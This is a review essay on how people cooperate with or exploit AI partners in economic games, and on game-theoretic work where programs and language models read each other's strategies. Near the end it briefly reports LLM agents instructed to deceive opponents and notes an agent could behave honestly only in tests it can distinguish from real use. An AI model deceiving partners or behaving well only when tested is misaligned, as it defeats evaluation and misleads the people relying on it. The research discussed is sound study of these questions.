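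March found that people often play both more selfishly and more rationally against computers, which may reconcile these readings. A selfish, rational player defects in a single prisoner's dilemma but may cooperate in a repeated one. Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) found results that fit this explanation when they had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against learning algorithms. The theoretical threshold for cooperation predicted people's choices better when the algorithm was built to maximise profit.

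*A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) pools the results of 146 studies published between 2003 and 2024, so it gives a better idea of the typical size of the effect. Each study compared people's responses to a machine with their responses to a human who had the same role and performed equally well. The table shows the four results closest to cooperation, from the 2025 preprint, *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*. Negative numbers mean that people showed less of the behaviour towards machines.

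| Behaviour | Studies | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial behaviour, such as sharing money | 9 | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 |
| Moral engagement, including guilt | 8 | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 |
| Strategic choices in economic games | 13 | −0.09 | −0.18 to 0.01 |
| Trusting behaviour | 18 | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 |

Effects are given in standard deviations, which measure how much participants differ from one another. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. When people choose between cooperating and defecting, and about half cooperate, one standard deviation is 50 percentage points. The ten-point loss in the false-label experiment is therefore about 0.2 standard deviations, and the seven-point difference in Dvorak and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma is about 0.14.

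The pooled effect for economic games corresponds to about 4 percentage points, and the interval includes zero. On this evidence, the typical machine penalty in strategic games is small, and the two best-known experiments found larger penalties than average. However, the average covers many kinds of economic game, so the penalty in the prisoner's dilemma could be larger.

The effect on prosocial behaviour is about seven times as large. Prosocial tasks include the dictator game, in which one person divides money and the other has no say. Giving money to a machine doesn't benefit the giver and usually benefits no one else. But in a strategic game, a selfish player may have a reason to cooperate with a machine, particularly if the game is repeated. The difference in effect size suggests that people withhold generosity from machines much more than cooperation that may benefit themselves. Reluctance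 to be generous to machines can't be the whole explanation, though, because people penalised ChatGPT even when a person received its earnings.

The near-zero result for trust looks inconsistent with Dvorak and colleagues' trust game, where the share of people sending money fell by 12 percentage points. This may be partly because Zhou and colleagues count relying on a partner under uncertainty as trusting behaviour. People can rely on a machine as readily as on a person and still be less willing to send it money. The studies also varied more in this category than in the other three, so the average may hide differences between situations.

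### Which people and which machines?

The penalty depends partly on who the participants are. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, compared participants in the United States and Japan in two economic games. Americans cooperated significantly less with artificial agents than with humans, whereas Japanese participants cooperated equally with both. This matters for the averages above because 50 of the 146 studies took place in the United States and only 12 in Japan. The way researchers describe the machine can also affect cooperation, as Bazazi et al. (2025) found in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*.

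Most of the studies in the meta-analysis also involved a single interaction, in a laboratory or online, and Dvorak and colleagues' participants never learned what their partners had done. Such experiments mostly measure what people assume about machines before dealing with one. They give a reasonable idea of how a buyer would answer a first email from Sam, but little idea of how that buyer would treat Sam after six months of punctual deliveries. The false-label experiment lasted 50 rounds, so it is more informative about long relationships, but its players could only choose moves and couldn't discuss them.

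Communication seems to matter a great deal. In an experiment by Anwar and Georgalos, people who chatted with GPT-5.2 before every round cooperated with it at least as much as with another person. The experiment included pairs of humans only in this condition, so it didn't test whether people would cooperate less with GPT-5.2 without chat before every round. The result therefore contradicts the earlier findings less directly than it may seem to.

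Other experiments also found no gap under particular conditions. In *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2022), about 60 to 80 percent of people cooperated with a partner that proposed cooperation and kept its word, whether human or AI. In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024), which had 1,152 participants, a fair AI agent drew as much cooperation as a human partner, but selfish and unconditionally helpful ones didn't. *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* (2026) found that cooperation in small groups depended on members' behaviour rather than on the AI label.

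The machines in the main studies are old by the standards of 2026. The false-label experiment used a bot from before chatbots could hold a useful conversation. Dvorak and colleagues used a version of ChatGPT from January 2023. The meta-analysis includes no studies of generative AI, because none that Zhou and colleagues found met their criteria.

In a single-round experiment without feedback, the machine's abilities can't affect the result directly, since participants never see it play. These experiments are dated because they relied on participants' idea of a machine at the time. Someone who read the word "bot" in December 2017 probably imagined something quite different from what a regular user of AI agents imagines today. Dvorak and colleagues found that having used ChatGPT made little difference, but nobody in their experiment could have used it for much more than a year. Repeating the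 false-label experiment with a current model and no chat would show whether the penalty has shrunk as machines have become familiar.

### Would drivers give way to an automated car?

If drivers refused to give way to automated cars, the machine penalty would matter well outside experimental games. But a driver can have good reasons to treat an automated car differently without being prejudiced against machines.

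Swapping the two lowest payoffs in the reference game turns it into chicken. If both drivers give way, each gets 30. If only one gives way, that driver gets 17 and the other 37, and if neither does, both get 0. Suppose a driver thinks that the other car will give way with probability *q*. The expected payoffs are then

giving way: 30*q* + 17(1 − *q*) = 17 + 13*q*

going first: 37*q*.

Going first is better when *q*, the chance that the other car gives way, exceeds 17/24, or about 71 percent. If human drivers give way 60 percent of the time and automated cars 99 percent, a selfish driver should give way to the humans and go ahead of the automated cars. The same driver would also go ahead of a human known to give way as often as the automated cars do.

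Counting how often people cut in front of automated cars therefore can't by itself show a machine penalty. A convincing field study would compare cars that drive the same way, with only some marked as automated, much as Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues gave the same bot two labels. It would also have to follow drivers over time, since they may learn how cautious the marked cars are.

In the driving experiment that Yasseri and colleagues describe, a person controlled each vehicle, so the result concerns how automation changes people's treatment of each other rather than of a machine. In 2023, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis had pairs of people steer robotic vehicles by remote control in a repeated coordination task. The researchers varied whether drivers had automatic help with braking or steering and whether the drivers could communicate. They tracked who made concessions from round to round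 and what happened after they switched the help off, and found that the help affected reciprocity between the drivers.

Yasseri and colleagues also cite a 2014 experiment by Waytz, Heafner and Epley, in which people trusted an automated vehicle more when they attributed a mind to it. This is evidence about whether people rely on a vehicle to drive well, not whether other drivers would cooperate with it, for example by letting it into their lane.

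## Is it distrust, or a readiness to exploit?

A driver who won't let an automated car into the lane may be afraid of what the car will do next. Another driver may be sure that it will wait, and see no reason to repay its patience. To tell distrust from exploitation, researchers compare what participants do with what they expect their partner to do, which gives four groups:

| | Expects the partner to cooperate | Expects the partner to defect |
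|---|---|---|
| **Cooperates** | mutual benefit | unconditional cooperation |
| **Defects** | exploitation | distrust |

If distrust explains the machine penalty, people should expect less cooperation from machines than from humans. If exploitation explains it, they should expect the same cooperation but return it less often. (The distrust group is less pure than its name suggests. Defecting pays in a prisoner's dilemma whatever the partner does, so some of these people would have defected on a partner they trusted too.)

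### Equal expectations, unequal treatment

Karpus and colleagues tested both predictions in *Algorithm exploitation*. They had reason to predict distrust because earlier studies had found that people mistrust forecasting algorithms. In the first four experiments, each participant played one single-round game for money against either an anonymous human or an AI. The AI cooperated as often as people had in the same game, and the instructions described it as a system under development that would reason similarly to humans.

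In the trust game, the first player could end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player then chose between 70 points each and taking 100 points while the first player got nothing. The table gives the percentage of participants who cooperated in each game and the percentage who expected their partner to.

| Decision | Cooperated with human | Cooperated with AI | Expected human to cooperate | Expected AI to cooperate |
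|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 74 | 78 | 56 | 55 |
| Trust game, second player | 75 | 34 | 79 | 83 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49 | 36 | 59 | 52 |
| Chicken | 69 | 56 | 67 | 70 |
| Stag hunt | 86 | 80 | 78 | 79 |

The second players in the trust game provide the clearest evidence of a readiness to exploit. Most had expected the AI to cooperate, and all of them knew that it had by the time they chose. Although they no longer risked being exploited, only 34 percent returned the AI's cooperation, compared with 75 percent who returned a human's. First players, who did face that risk, trusted the AI as often as they trusted people.

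In the prisoner's dilemma, both motives could have played a part. Among participants who expected cooperation, 71 percent cooperated with a human and 54 percent with an AI. Among those who expected defection, about one in six cooperated with either. If participants had expected as much cooperation from the AI as from a human, but their cooperation rate for each expectation had stayed the same, about 39 percent would have cooperated with the AI instead of 36. Lower expectations therefore account for only 3 or 4 points of the 13-point gap, depending on the calculation.

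That estimate is rough, because each group had only about 100 people. The 7-point difference in expectations wasn't statistically significant, but the true difference could be as large as 20 points. Karpus and colleagues also used one-sided tests, which count only a difference in the predicted direction. With the usual two-sided test, the gaps in cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken would narrowly miss significance. The 41-point gap in the trust game would still be clearly significant, so the evidence for exploitation comes mainly from that game.

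Telling participants that the AI would reason like a person might have raised their expectations of it. In four further experiments with 636 people, the researchers either left out this claim or added that the AI earned money for an institution. Participants still didn't expect it to cooperate less than a human, and second players in the trust game still exploited it. In the chicken game, more people cooperated than before. Karpus and colleagues attributed this partly to less exploitation and partly to greater caution, perhaps because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

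Stated expectations can also mislead, because people who have decided to defect may claim they expected the same from their partner. Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2021), in *The “Human Factor” in Prisoner’s Dilemma Cooperation*, reduced this problem by giving participants an incentive to report their true expectations. Their AI had learned from earlier sessions to imitate human decisions. At the start of each game, people expected about as much cooperation from it as from a human, but over repeated games they cooperated 20 to 40 percent of the time with the AI and 60 to 80 percent with other people. The researchers attribute the gap to a lack of empathy with the machine, not fear of it.

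One could still object that the AI's move in the trust game wasn't kind. Even a selfish first player would cooperate if they expected repayment, because they would gain 40 points, so the second player may feel that they owe nothing in return. Karpus and colleagues designed a three-move game to address this. The participant first decides whether to let the partner move. The partner can then take a safe payoff or hand the decision back, which risks that payoff with no chance of a larger one. Finally, the participant chooses between $1 each and $2 for themselves.

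Handing the decision back is therefore a pure favour. Among participants who let their partner move and received this favour, 43 percent shared the money when the partner was human and 22 percent when it was an AI. They must have expected the favour, because letting the partner move makes no sense otherwise. With an AI partner, 91 percent of participants had let it move.

### Do people want to beat machines?

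Where defecting on a cooperator both earns a player more points and puts them ahead of their partner, the participants might simply have wanted to beat the machine. The stag hunt separates the wish to earn more from the wish to win. In Karpus and colleagues' version, two cooperators get 100 points each, a defector gets 50 whatever the partner does, and a lone cooperator gets nothing. A player who expects the partner to cooperate can win 50 to 0 by defecting, but would earn 50 points more by cooperating.

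Eighty percent of people cooperated with the AI and 86 percent with a human, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. If people mainly wanted to beat machines, many would have refused to cooperate with the AI, even at a loss to themselves.

This is evidence against a strong wish to win, though not against a weak one. Dvorak and colleagues found a gap of the same size in their stag hunt, where the larger sample made it significant. Among people who expected cooperation, Karpus and colleagues did find a significant drop in cooperation, from 98 percent with a human to 91 percent with an AI, which they attribute to participants being less confident in their predictions about the AI. That is a mild kind of distrust, and one would expect to see it in the stag hunt, where fear is the only reason to defect.

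### Guilt, in America and Japan

After each game, Karpus and colleagues asked participants how they felt about the result. In the three-move game, people who had kept all the money felt significantly less guilty when their partner was an AI.

In a later study, Karpus and colleagues had 600 people in Japan play the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma and compared them with the American participants from 2021. Americans who had exploited a human rated their guilt at 1.5 on average on a scale from 0 to 6, while those who had exploited an AI rated theirs at 0.7.

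Both numbers are low, but the comparison probably understates the difference because it includes only people who exploited their partner. People who would have felt terrible about exploiting a human had a good reason not to do it. A quarter of American second players exploited a human, while two-thirds exploited an AI, so the group that exploited a human probably contains fewer people who feel guilt easily.

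Japanese participants who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5, about the same as for exploiting a human. They also treated humans and AI agents more alike. Second players in the trust game repaid 66 percent of humans and 56 percent of AI agents, and in the prisoner's dilemma 41 or 42 percent cooperated whether their partner was a human or an AI.

Distrust doesn't explain the difference between the countries. In Japan, 82 percent of second players expected a human to cooperate and 70 percent expected an AI to. American second players expected slightly more cooperation from the AI than from a human, but exploited the AI far more.

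The evidence doesn't rule out exploitation of machines in Japan. Japanese second players repaid the AI less often, by 10 percentage points, and Karpus and colleagues calculate that their study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one they observed. The evidence that Japanese participants exploit machines less is much stronger, but it comes mainly from the trust game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the difference between the two countries wasn't significant.

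The link with guilt is also only a correlation. People may cooperate because they expect to feel guilty otherwise, or something else may cause both the guilt and the cooperation. Karpus and colleagues speculate about several possible causes, including a greater tendency in Japan to believe that robots can feel, concern for reputation, and imagining a person who benefits from the AI's success.

### What if nobody is hurt?

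An American who feels no guilt about exploiting a machine may be justified, since the machine has no use for its winnings. Karpus and colleagues accept that exploiting such a partner may often be rational. If people exploit machines for this reason, we would expect them to stop when a person bears the loss.

Most experiments don't tell participants whether anyone receives the machine's winnings. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) checked the instructions of 160 studies and found that 132 gave no information about what happened to the winnings. Only nine paid them to a person.

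The researchers then ran an experiment with 1,198 people, of whom 899 made decisions. Some played a dictator game, in which they chose 30 times between two ways of dividing money, one better for themselves. Others made the same choices after a partner had chosen to let them decide. The groups differed in who the partner was and who received the partner's money.

| Partner | Who received the partner's money | Less selfish choices |
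|---|---|---|
| Human | that person | 29.9% |
| Machine | an uninvolved participant | 24.3% |
| Machine | its programmer | 23.5% |
| Machine | participants weren't told | 14.5% |
| Machine | the machine | 13.4% |
| Machine | nobody | 9.4% |

Naming a human beneficiary restored most of the generosity that people withheld from machines, but a gap of about 6 percentage points remained. In the first three rows of the table, the same money went to a person, so the machine's presence made some difference by itself. Von Schenk and colleagues suggest that it makes the recipient seem more distant to the giver.

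They also estimated how much weight, β, people gave to the partner's payoff when they were ahead:

value of an outcome = (1 − β) × own payoff + β × partner's payoff

The average weight, β, was 0.35 for a human, about 0.25 for a machine that earned money for a human, and close to zero for the other machines. In the reference game, mutual cooperation is worth 30 whatever the weight, while defecting on a cooperator is worth 37(1 − β). For a player with average weights, defecting is worth 24 against a human, about 28 against a machine that earns money for a human, and at least 35 against a machine that doesn't. This player would cooperate with the first two and exploit the third. The weights come from different games and may not carry over exactly, but they show how a moderate change in concern can reverse a choice.

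People also seem to form convenient beliefs about who receives the machine's earnings. Among the participants who were given no information about this, 42 percent said afterwards that nobody had been paid. When von Schenk and colleagues showed the same instructions to 150 people who weren't playing, only 18 percent thought so. Believing that there was no victim helped the players justify their behaviour. This is a case of motive opacity, since the participants didn't know whom the machine was earning for, and many assumed what suited them.

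People sometimes exploit an artificial agent even when it acts on behalf of a human. In *Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025), people played the prisoner's dilemma against such an agent. In single rounds, they cooperated with it about as often as with a human partner. In repeated games, they cooperated less with the agent and were more likely to defect while expecting it to cooperate.

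The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because they make different comparisons. Von Schenk and colleagues compared machines that earned for somebody with machines that earned for nobody, and found a large difference. Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues compared an agent that earned for somebody with a human partner. People can be much more considerate towards a machine when somebody benefits from its earnings, but still less considerate than they would be towards a person, as the 6-point gap in the first experiment suggests.

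The tasks also differed. In the dictator game, participants have little to consider apart from who gets the money, but in a repeated prisoner's dilemma they also have to guess how their partner will react to a defection. They may exploit an agent because they expect it to forgive more readily than a person would, regardless of who receives its earnings. The experiment doesn't establish whether participants expected this, but such an expectation would help explain why the gap appeared only with repetition.

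In Dvorak and colleagues' trust game, where a person also received the machine's earnings, second players returned only slightly less to ChatGPT than to a human. Karpus and colleagues found a much larger difference. Giving the earnings to an institution seems to have less effect, since people still exploited the AI that earned money for one. People probably sympathize more easily with a stranger than with an institution.

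### Gender labels, distrust and exploitation

Distrust and exploitation can also change in opposite directions, which makes the total penalty look smaller than either change. Bazazi et al. had 402 people in the United Kingdom play single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a series of partners, and asked each time what they expected the partner to do. A label described each partner as a human or an AI, and in most rounds also as male, female, non-binary or without a gender. The partners' moves were random, so only the labels distinguished them.

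The table divides all the decisions into three groups. (The figures are rounded and may not add up to 100.)

| Partner's label | Cooperated | Defected, expecting defection (distrust) | Defected, expecting cooperation (exploitation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 51% | 35% | 15% |
| AI | 48% | 31% | 21% |
| Female | 59% | 21% | 20% |
| Male | 40% | 49% | 11% |
| Non-binary | 50% | 28% | 22% |
| No gender | 49% | 32% | 19% |

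With AI partners, exploitation was about 7 percentage points more common and distrust about 4 points less common. These changes partly offset each other, so recording only the moves would have shown just a 3-point drop in overall cooperation, which wasn't statistically significant.

A partner's gender label changed people's reasons for defecting far more than whether the partner was human or AI. In 82 percent of defections against partners labelled male, participants expected the partner to defect too. When they defected against a partner labelled female, they were almost as likely to be exploiting her as distrusting her. Participants cooperated most with partners labelled female and least with those labelled male, and this ranking was similar for humans and AI agents.

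Exploitation was most common towards female AI agents. People cooperated with them 55 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for human women, and no other gender label showed a significant gap between AI and human partners. This was one of four comparisons, so the result is more likely to be due to chance than if it had been the only test. Male participants cooperated with AI agents 43 percent of the time and with humans 48 percent, mainly because they exploited the AI agents more. Female participants hardly distinguished between AI agents and humans.

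In Bazazi et al.'s results, people distrusted human men most often. The paper's summary wrongly says that people distrusted male AI agents more than human men. LMU's press release, *Humans bring gender bias to interactions with AI* (2025), is closer to the results because it describes distrust of both as similar.

The shift from distrust to exploitation may instead reflect how people justify defecting. People who defect on a human may excuse themselves by believing that the human would have defected too, while people who defect on a machine may not feel any need for an excuse. They would then admit to exploiting machines but call the same behaviour distrust when the partner was human. The convenient beliefs that von Schenk and colleagues found make this plausible. However, Karpus and colleagues found that it made no difference whether participants predicted their partner's choice before or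 after making their own, and the second players in the trust game couldn't use this excuse because they already knew that their partner had cooperated.

Exploitation of machines isn't universal, even in studies that measure it this way. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), participants most often expected cooperation and cooperated themselves, whether their partners were labelled human or AI. Exploitation was fairly rare, and mutual defection was somewhat more common with partners labelled human. This is consistent with Bazazi et al.'s finding that people don't distrust machines more than humans, but it doesn't show the same marked readiness to exploit them.

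### What people think a machine can feel

Guilt makes sense only towards something that can suffer. The review *Robots As Intentional Agents* reports that people feel less guilty about harming agents they regard as mindless. Psychologists distinguish at least two aspects of having a mind, **experience** (the ability to feel) and **agency** (the ability to plan and to take responsibility for one's actions). People typically credit machines with some agency and almost no experience.

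Oudah, Makovi and colleagues (2024), in *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust*, tested whether beliefs about a robot's capacity to feel and its capacity to act affect different kinds of behaviour. They told 150 people that a robot could or couldn't feel pain, and that it could or couldn't plan its actions and control itself. Participants then decided how much money to give the robot in a dictator game and how much to send it in a trust game.

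People gave more to robots that could supposedly feel, and sent more in the trust game to robots that could supposedly plan. Each effect held whether or not the robot had the other ability. This suggests that people who believe a machine can plan but not feel will trust it reasonably well and treat it selfishly. The American second players treated the AI in roughly this way.

The experiment had few participants in each condition, and telling someone that a robot feels pain strongly hints at how to treat it. A larger experiment, with 730 people, found the same two associations using pictures that ranged from machine-like to human-like, although the pictures may have differed in other ways, such as attractiveness. Oudah and colleagues didn't study the prisoner's dilemma, in which either belief could affect the choice.

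These findings seem to contradict an older idea, known as **computers are social actors**, that people apply social rules to machines out of habit, even when they know the machine isn't a person. For example, Bazazi et al. cite Nass and Moon (2000) as evidence that people extend gender stereotypes to computers with male or female voices. If people applied every social rule to machines, there would be no machine penalty.

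The experiments suggest that people apply some social rules to machines more readily than others. Participants predicted an AI's behaviour much as they predicted a person's, including the stereotype that men are less cooperative, but they were less ready to extend the duty to repay a favour. Yasseri and colleagues describe this as giving machines a weaker claim to reciprocal treatment. In von Schenk and colleagues' experiment, participants reciprocated only when a human received the machine's money, which suggests that they weren't acting out of blind habit.

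Karpus and colleagues suggest another reason why people may not feel obliged to return a machine's favours. They may see a person who cooperates as having resisted the temptation to be selfish, but a machine that cooperates as a program pursuing the goal it was given. Repaying a sacrifice feels like a duty, but people may feel no such duty if they think the machine sacrificed nothing. None of these experiments tests this idea directly.

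### When people do expect less from machines

Distrust is a more plausible explanation in the experiment where ChatGPT decided for another participant. PsyPost reported that people expected ChatGPT to be self-serving, which fits their reluctance to send it money in the trust game and to cooperate with it in the stag hunt. The players who moved first in Karpus and colleagues' study showed no such caution.

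Some of the disagreement may come from how participants pictured the AI. Karpus and colleagues' AI was an unnamed system, while ChatGPT was a product people had read about and in many cases used. ChatGPT's earnings also went to a person, which gave participants less reason to exploit it and may have made distrust the more visible motive.

Expectations also depend on how a machine behaves. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, participants who had dealt with selfish agents mostly expected defection, while those paired with fair agents expected more cooperation than participants in human pairs did. The question was what *other participants* would do in the same situation, so it measured trust in the agents only indirectly. But participants also rated the fair agents as more trustworthy than humans.

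"Distrust" is therefore a good description of people who won't make the first move towards a machine, which does sometimes happen. But it doesn't fit most of the machine penalty in the experiments that asked about expectations, and it is wrong for the second players who kept the money after the AI had trusted them. Most of those players had expected the AI to cooperate, so the usual black-box explanation, which assumes that people expect defection, has the same weakness. If the furniture buyer expects Sam to be candid about the schedule and still hides its own slack, explaining how Sam calculates delivery dates probably won't change that. The buyer might behave better on learning that someone in the supplier's warehouse has to work the weekend whenever Sam gives way.

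## Why should it matter whether a partner's reasoning can be read?

Explaining how Sam calculates delivery dates might not make the buyer more candid, but other kinds of transparency could. Game theorists and psychologists give several reasons why it matters whether one party can read another. They disagree about what has to be readable, and some of their arguments imply that people will treat a cooperative machine worse once they can read it.

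### The fear of being found out

Standard game theory assumes that players are opaque, meaning that if you planned to cooperate and then change your mind, your partner's move stays the same. Capraro and Halpern (2016) drop this assumption in *Translucent Players*. In their theory, people intend to cooperate by default, but believe that if they switch to defecting, a partner may notice (perhaps from a guilty look) and defect too.

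When strangers play anonymously over computers, the belief that a partner can read your intentions is false. Capraro and Halpern argue that people bring this belief with them from daily life, where faces and gossip do reveal plans. They cite experiments by Thomas Gilovich and colleagues in which liars overestimated how easily others could detect their lies. They also cite studies in which pictures of watching eyes made people more generous or less likely to litter, although feeling watched is not quite the same as feeling that your intentions can be read.

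In the reference game, suppose your partner will cooperate with probability *q* unless they notice that you are about to defect, which they do with probability *a*. Cooperating earns you 30*q* on average. If you defect, the chance that your partner cooperates falls from *q* to (1 − *a*)*q*, so you earn 17 + 20(1 − *a*)*q*. Cooperating pays at least as well when

*a* ≥ (17 − 10*q*) / (20*q*).

If a partner is sure to cooperate unless they detect that a selfish player plans to defect, the selfish player will cooperate only if the chance of detection is at least 0.35. This is also the lowest chance of another round that sustains cooperation in the repeated game. If the partner's probability of cooperating when they detect nothing, *q*, is 0.8, the chance of detection has to be at least 0.56. If *q* is below 17/30, or about 57 percent, a selfish player does better by defecting even if detection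 is certain. Being easy to read therefore makes a selfish player cooperate only if they also trust their partner.

*Translucent Players* (2018), a longer version of the paper, proves a simpler condition for games in which a player pays a cost *c* to give the partner a benefit *b*. Cooperating is worthwhile if *a* × *q* × *b* is at least *c*. This correctly predicts that people cooperate more when the benefit is large relative to the cost.

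The theory also fits an odd result from the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky. In their single-round prisoner's dilemma, 63 percent of people defected when they didn't know their partner's choice, compared with about 90 percent when they knew it. Once the partner has chosen, detection can't change that choice, so a player who cooperated only from fear of detection no longer has a reason to cooperate.

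The theory's main weakness is that Capraro and Halpern didn't measure whether people believe they are readable, or how strongly. They also acknowledge that a rival model by the economists Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin predicts the same patterns in all four games they studied. In that model, people care about the group's total payoff and about whoever ends up worst off, and detection plays no part.

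A machine that people play against through a keyboard can't see a guilty look. If people believe this, *a* is zero, and defecting earns them 7 points more even when they are certain that the machine will cooperate. The theory therefore predicts that people will exploit machines without distrusting them, which is roughly what Karpus and colleagues found in the prisoner's dilemma. It also predicts little difference in how people treat humans and machines in their stag hunt, where a defector got 50 points whatever the partner did, so detection couldn't lower the defector's score.

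But it can't explain their most striking result. The second players in the trust game moved last, so neither a human nor a machine could punish them, yet the difference in how players treated the two was largest there. Capraro and Halpern have a second version of the theory, in which players worry that people they know will find out and think less of them. That could explain the result if people expect less disapproval for exploiting a machine, but then the machine's inability to read the players would be irrelevant.

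In either version, the machine's own opacity matters at most indirectly, by making it harder to guess whether the machine will cooperate. The first version implies that people would cooperate more with a machine if they thought it could detect their intentions, for example from their wording or through a camera, even if they had no idea how it worked. None of the machine-penalty experiments described so far varied this belief.

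### Programs that read each other's code

People reveal their intentions only in hints, but a program can show another program its whole decision rule. It can then commit to a move on the condition that the other side does the same. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives legal contracts and shops' promises to match a competitor's price as everyday examples of such commitments. If every shop makes that promise, none can win customers by charging less.

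Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, applied this idea to a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Instead of choosing a move, each player submits a program, which can read the other player's program before it moves. Suppose both players submit this one:

*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

The two texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 30 points. If you submit a different program, the texts no longer match and your partner's program defects. You then get 17 points if your program defects and 0 if it cooperates. Both are less than 30, so neither player gains by changing programs. Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium. An ordinary promise to cooperate doesn't achieve this, because you could still defect after your partner believed you. Here, your partner's program reads the same program that makes your move.

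The method works in many games besides the prisoner's dilemma. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any achievable outcome in which every player gets at least the lowest score the others could force on them. In the reference game, that score is 17 points. The programs don't guarantee cooperation, though, because two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium.

Comparing texts is a fragile way to recognise a cooperative partner. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that if a program cooperates only with exact copies of itself, adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect, even though comments don't change what a program does. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a world of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

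They studied a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, nobody can exploit it. It is less obvious what happens when two FairBots meet, since each seems to be waiting for the other. They cooperate, for the following reason:

1. Each FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate.
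2. If there were a proof that both cooperate, each would find it, and both would cooperate.
3. The proof system can establish step 2 for itself. It can therefore prove the statement "if there is a proof that both cooperate, then both cooperate".
4. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, states that if such a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S.
5. So there is a proof that both cooperate. Each FairBot finds it and cooperates.

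The argument depends only on what the programs do, so two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. It also works for programs that can search only for proofs up to a certain length, if the limit is high enough.

Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) uses simulation instead of proof. His program usually simulates how the other program would play against it, then copies that move. With a small probability it cooperates without simulating, which stops two such programs from simulating each other for ever. This works much like tit-for-tat in a single round. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider such programs relatively robust because they respond in the same way to any two programs that behave alike.

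Most AI agents have no code that a partner could usefully read. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that a neural network's strategy is stored in millions of numbers that other agents can't interpret. They propose that agents write their strategies as ordinary code, which a language model can read.

Readable code is useful only if it determines the agent's move. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove that partial transparency adds nothing if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other side sees. The equilibria in which nobody randomises then have the same outcomes as in the ordinary game, which in a prisoner's dilemma played once means mutual defection. For example, seeing Sam's instructions wouldn't protect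 the buyer if the supplier could add a line the buyer couldn't see. Tests have the same weakness if the supplier can tell them from real orders, since Sam could then be honest only in the tests.

### Trying it with language models

Until recently, programs were bad at reading each other's code. *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* describes an early tournament with 21 entries in which the three most successful programs ignored their opponents' code and moved at random.

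Language models are much better at predicting a strategy's behavior from its code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) showed several models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the researchers removed comments and disguised the strategies' names, and 84 percent when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

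The researchers then had agents running on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play ten-round games for them. Before writing a new program, each agent could read its opponent's previous one. The researchers told some agents simply to maximise their score, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents gained only moderately from the honest ones. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents soon wrote simpler programs, often variants of tit-for-tat, that responded to the opponent's moves and largely ignored its code. A simulation in which successful types spread had two stable outcomes, one with only honest agents and the other with only deceptive ones.

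This experiment shows that language models can play such games. It does not show that reading code makes them cooperate, because the games were repeated and the agents could have cooperated without reading any code.

A better test uses single-round decisions. In November 2025, *The Open Strategy Dictator Game*, a post on the forum LessWrong, invited people to submit strategies written in plain English. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, reports a tournament between nine of these strategies. In each round, one strategy acted as dictator and either split 60 units equally with a recipient or took everything. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read both texts and worked out which choice the dictator's strategy implied. Every strategy played both roles against every other and against itself.

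| Strategy | Shares with | Shared with Generous? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | those that would share with it | yes | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | cooperators, unless they are too generous | no | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | those that would share with an unconditional sharer | yes | 57.7 |
| Conditional cooperator | those that reciprocate | no | 56.3 |
| Anti-exploiter | those that seem cooperative or kind | yes | 55.6 |
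| Universalizability | those whose copies would cooperate with one another | yes | 55.6 |
| Intelligence | those whose decisions depend on the recipient | no | 52.9 |
| Generous | everyone | yes | 48.1 |
| Selfish | nobody | no | 40.4 |

Selfish came last because every strategy except Generous could read what it was and refused to share with it. Generous came second to last because Selfish and three of the conditional strategies took everything from it. These losses had a large effect on scores, which rose more and more slowly with the amount received. Getting a share therefore raised a score about five times as much as giving one lowered it.

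Glass also simulated populations in which successful strategies spread. With strong selection, Generous died out in about 80 percent of the starting mixtures. In the rest, it survived at about 17 percent of the population because Chivalry was common enough to punish strategies that took from Generous. So a strategy whose kindness is readable can survive, but it may need others to defend it.

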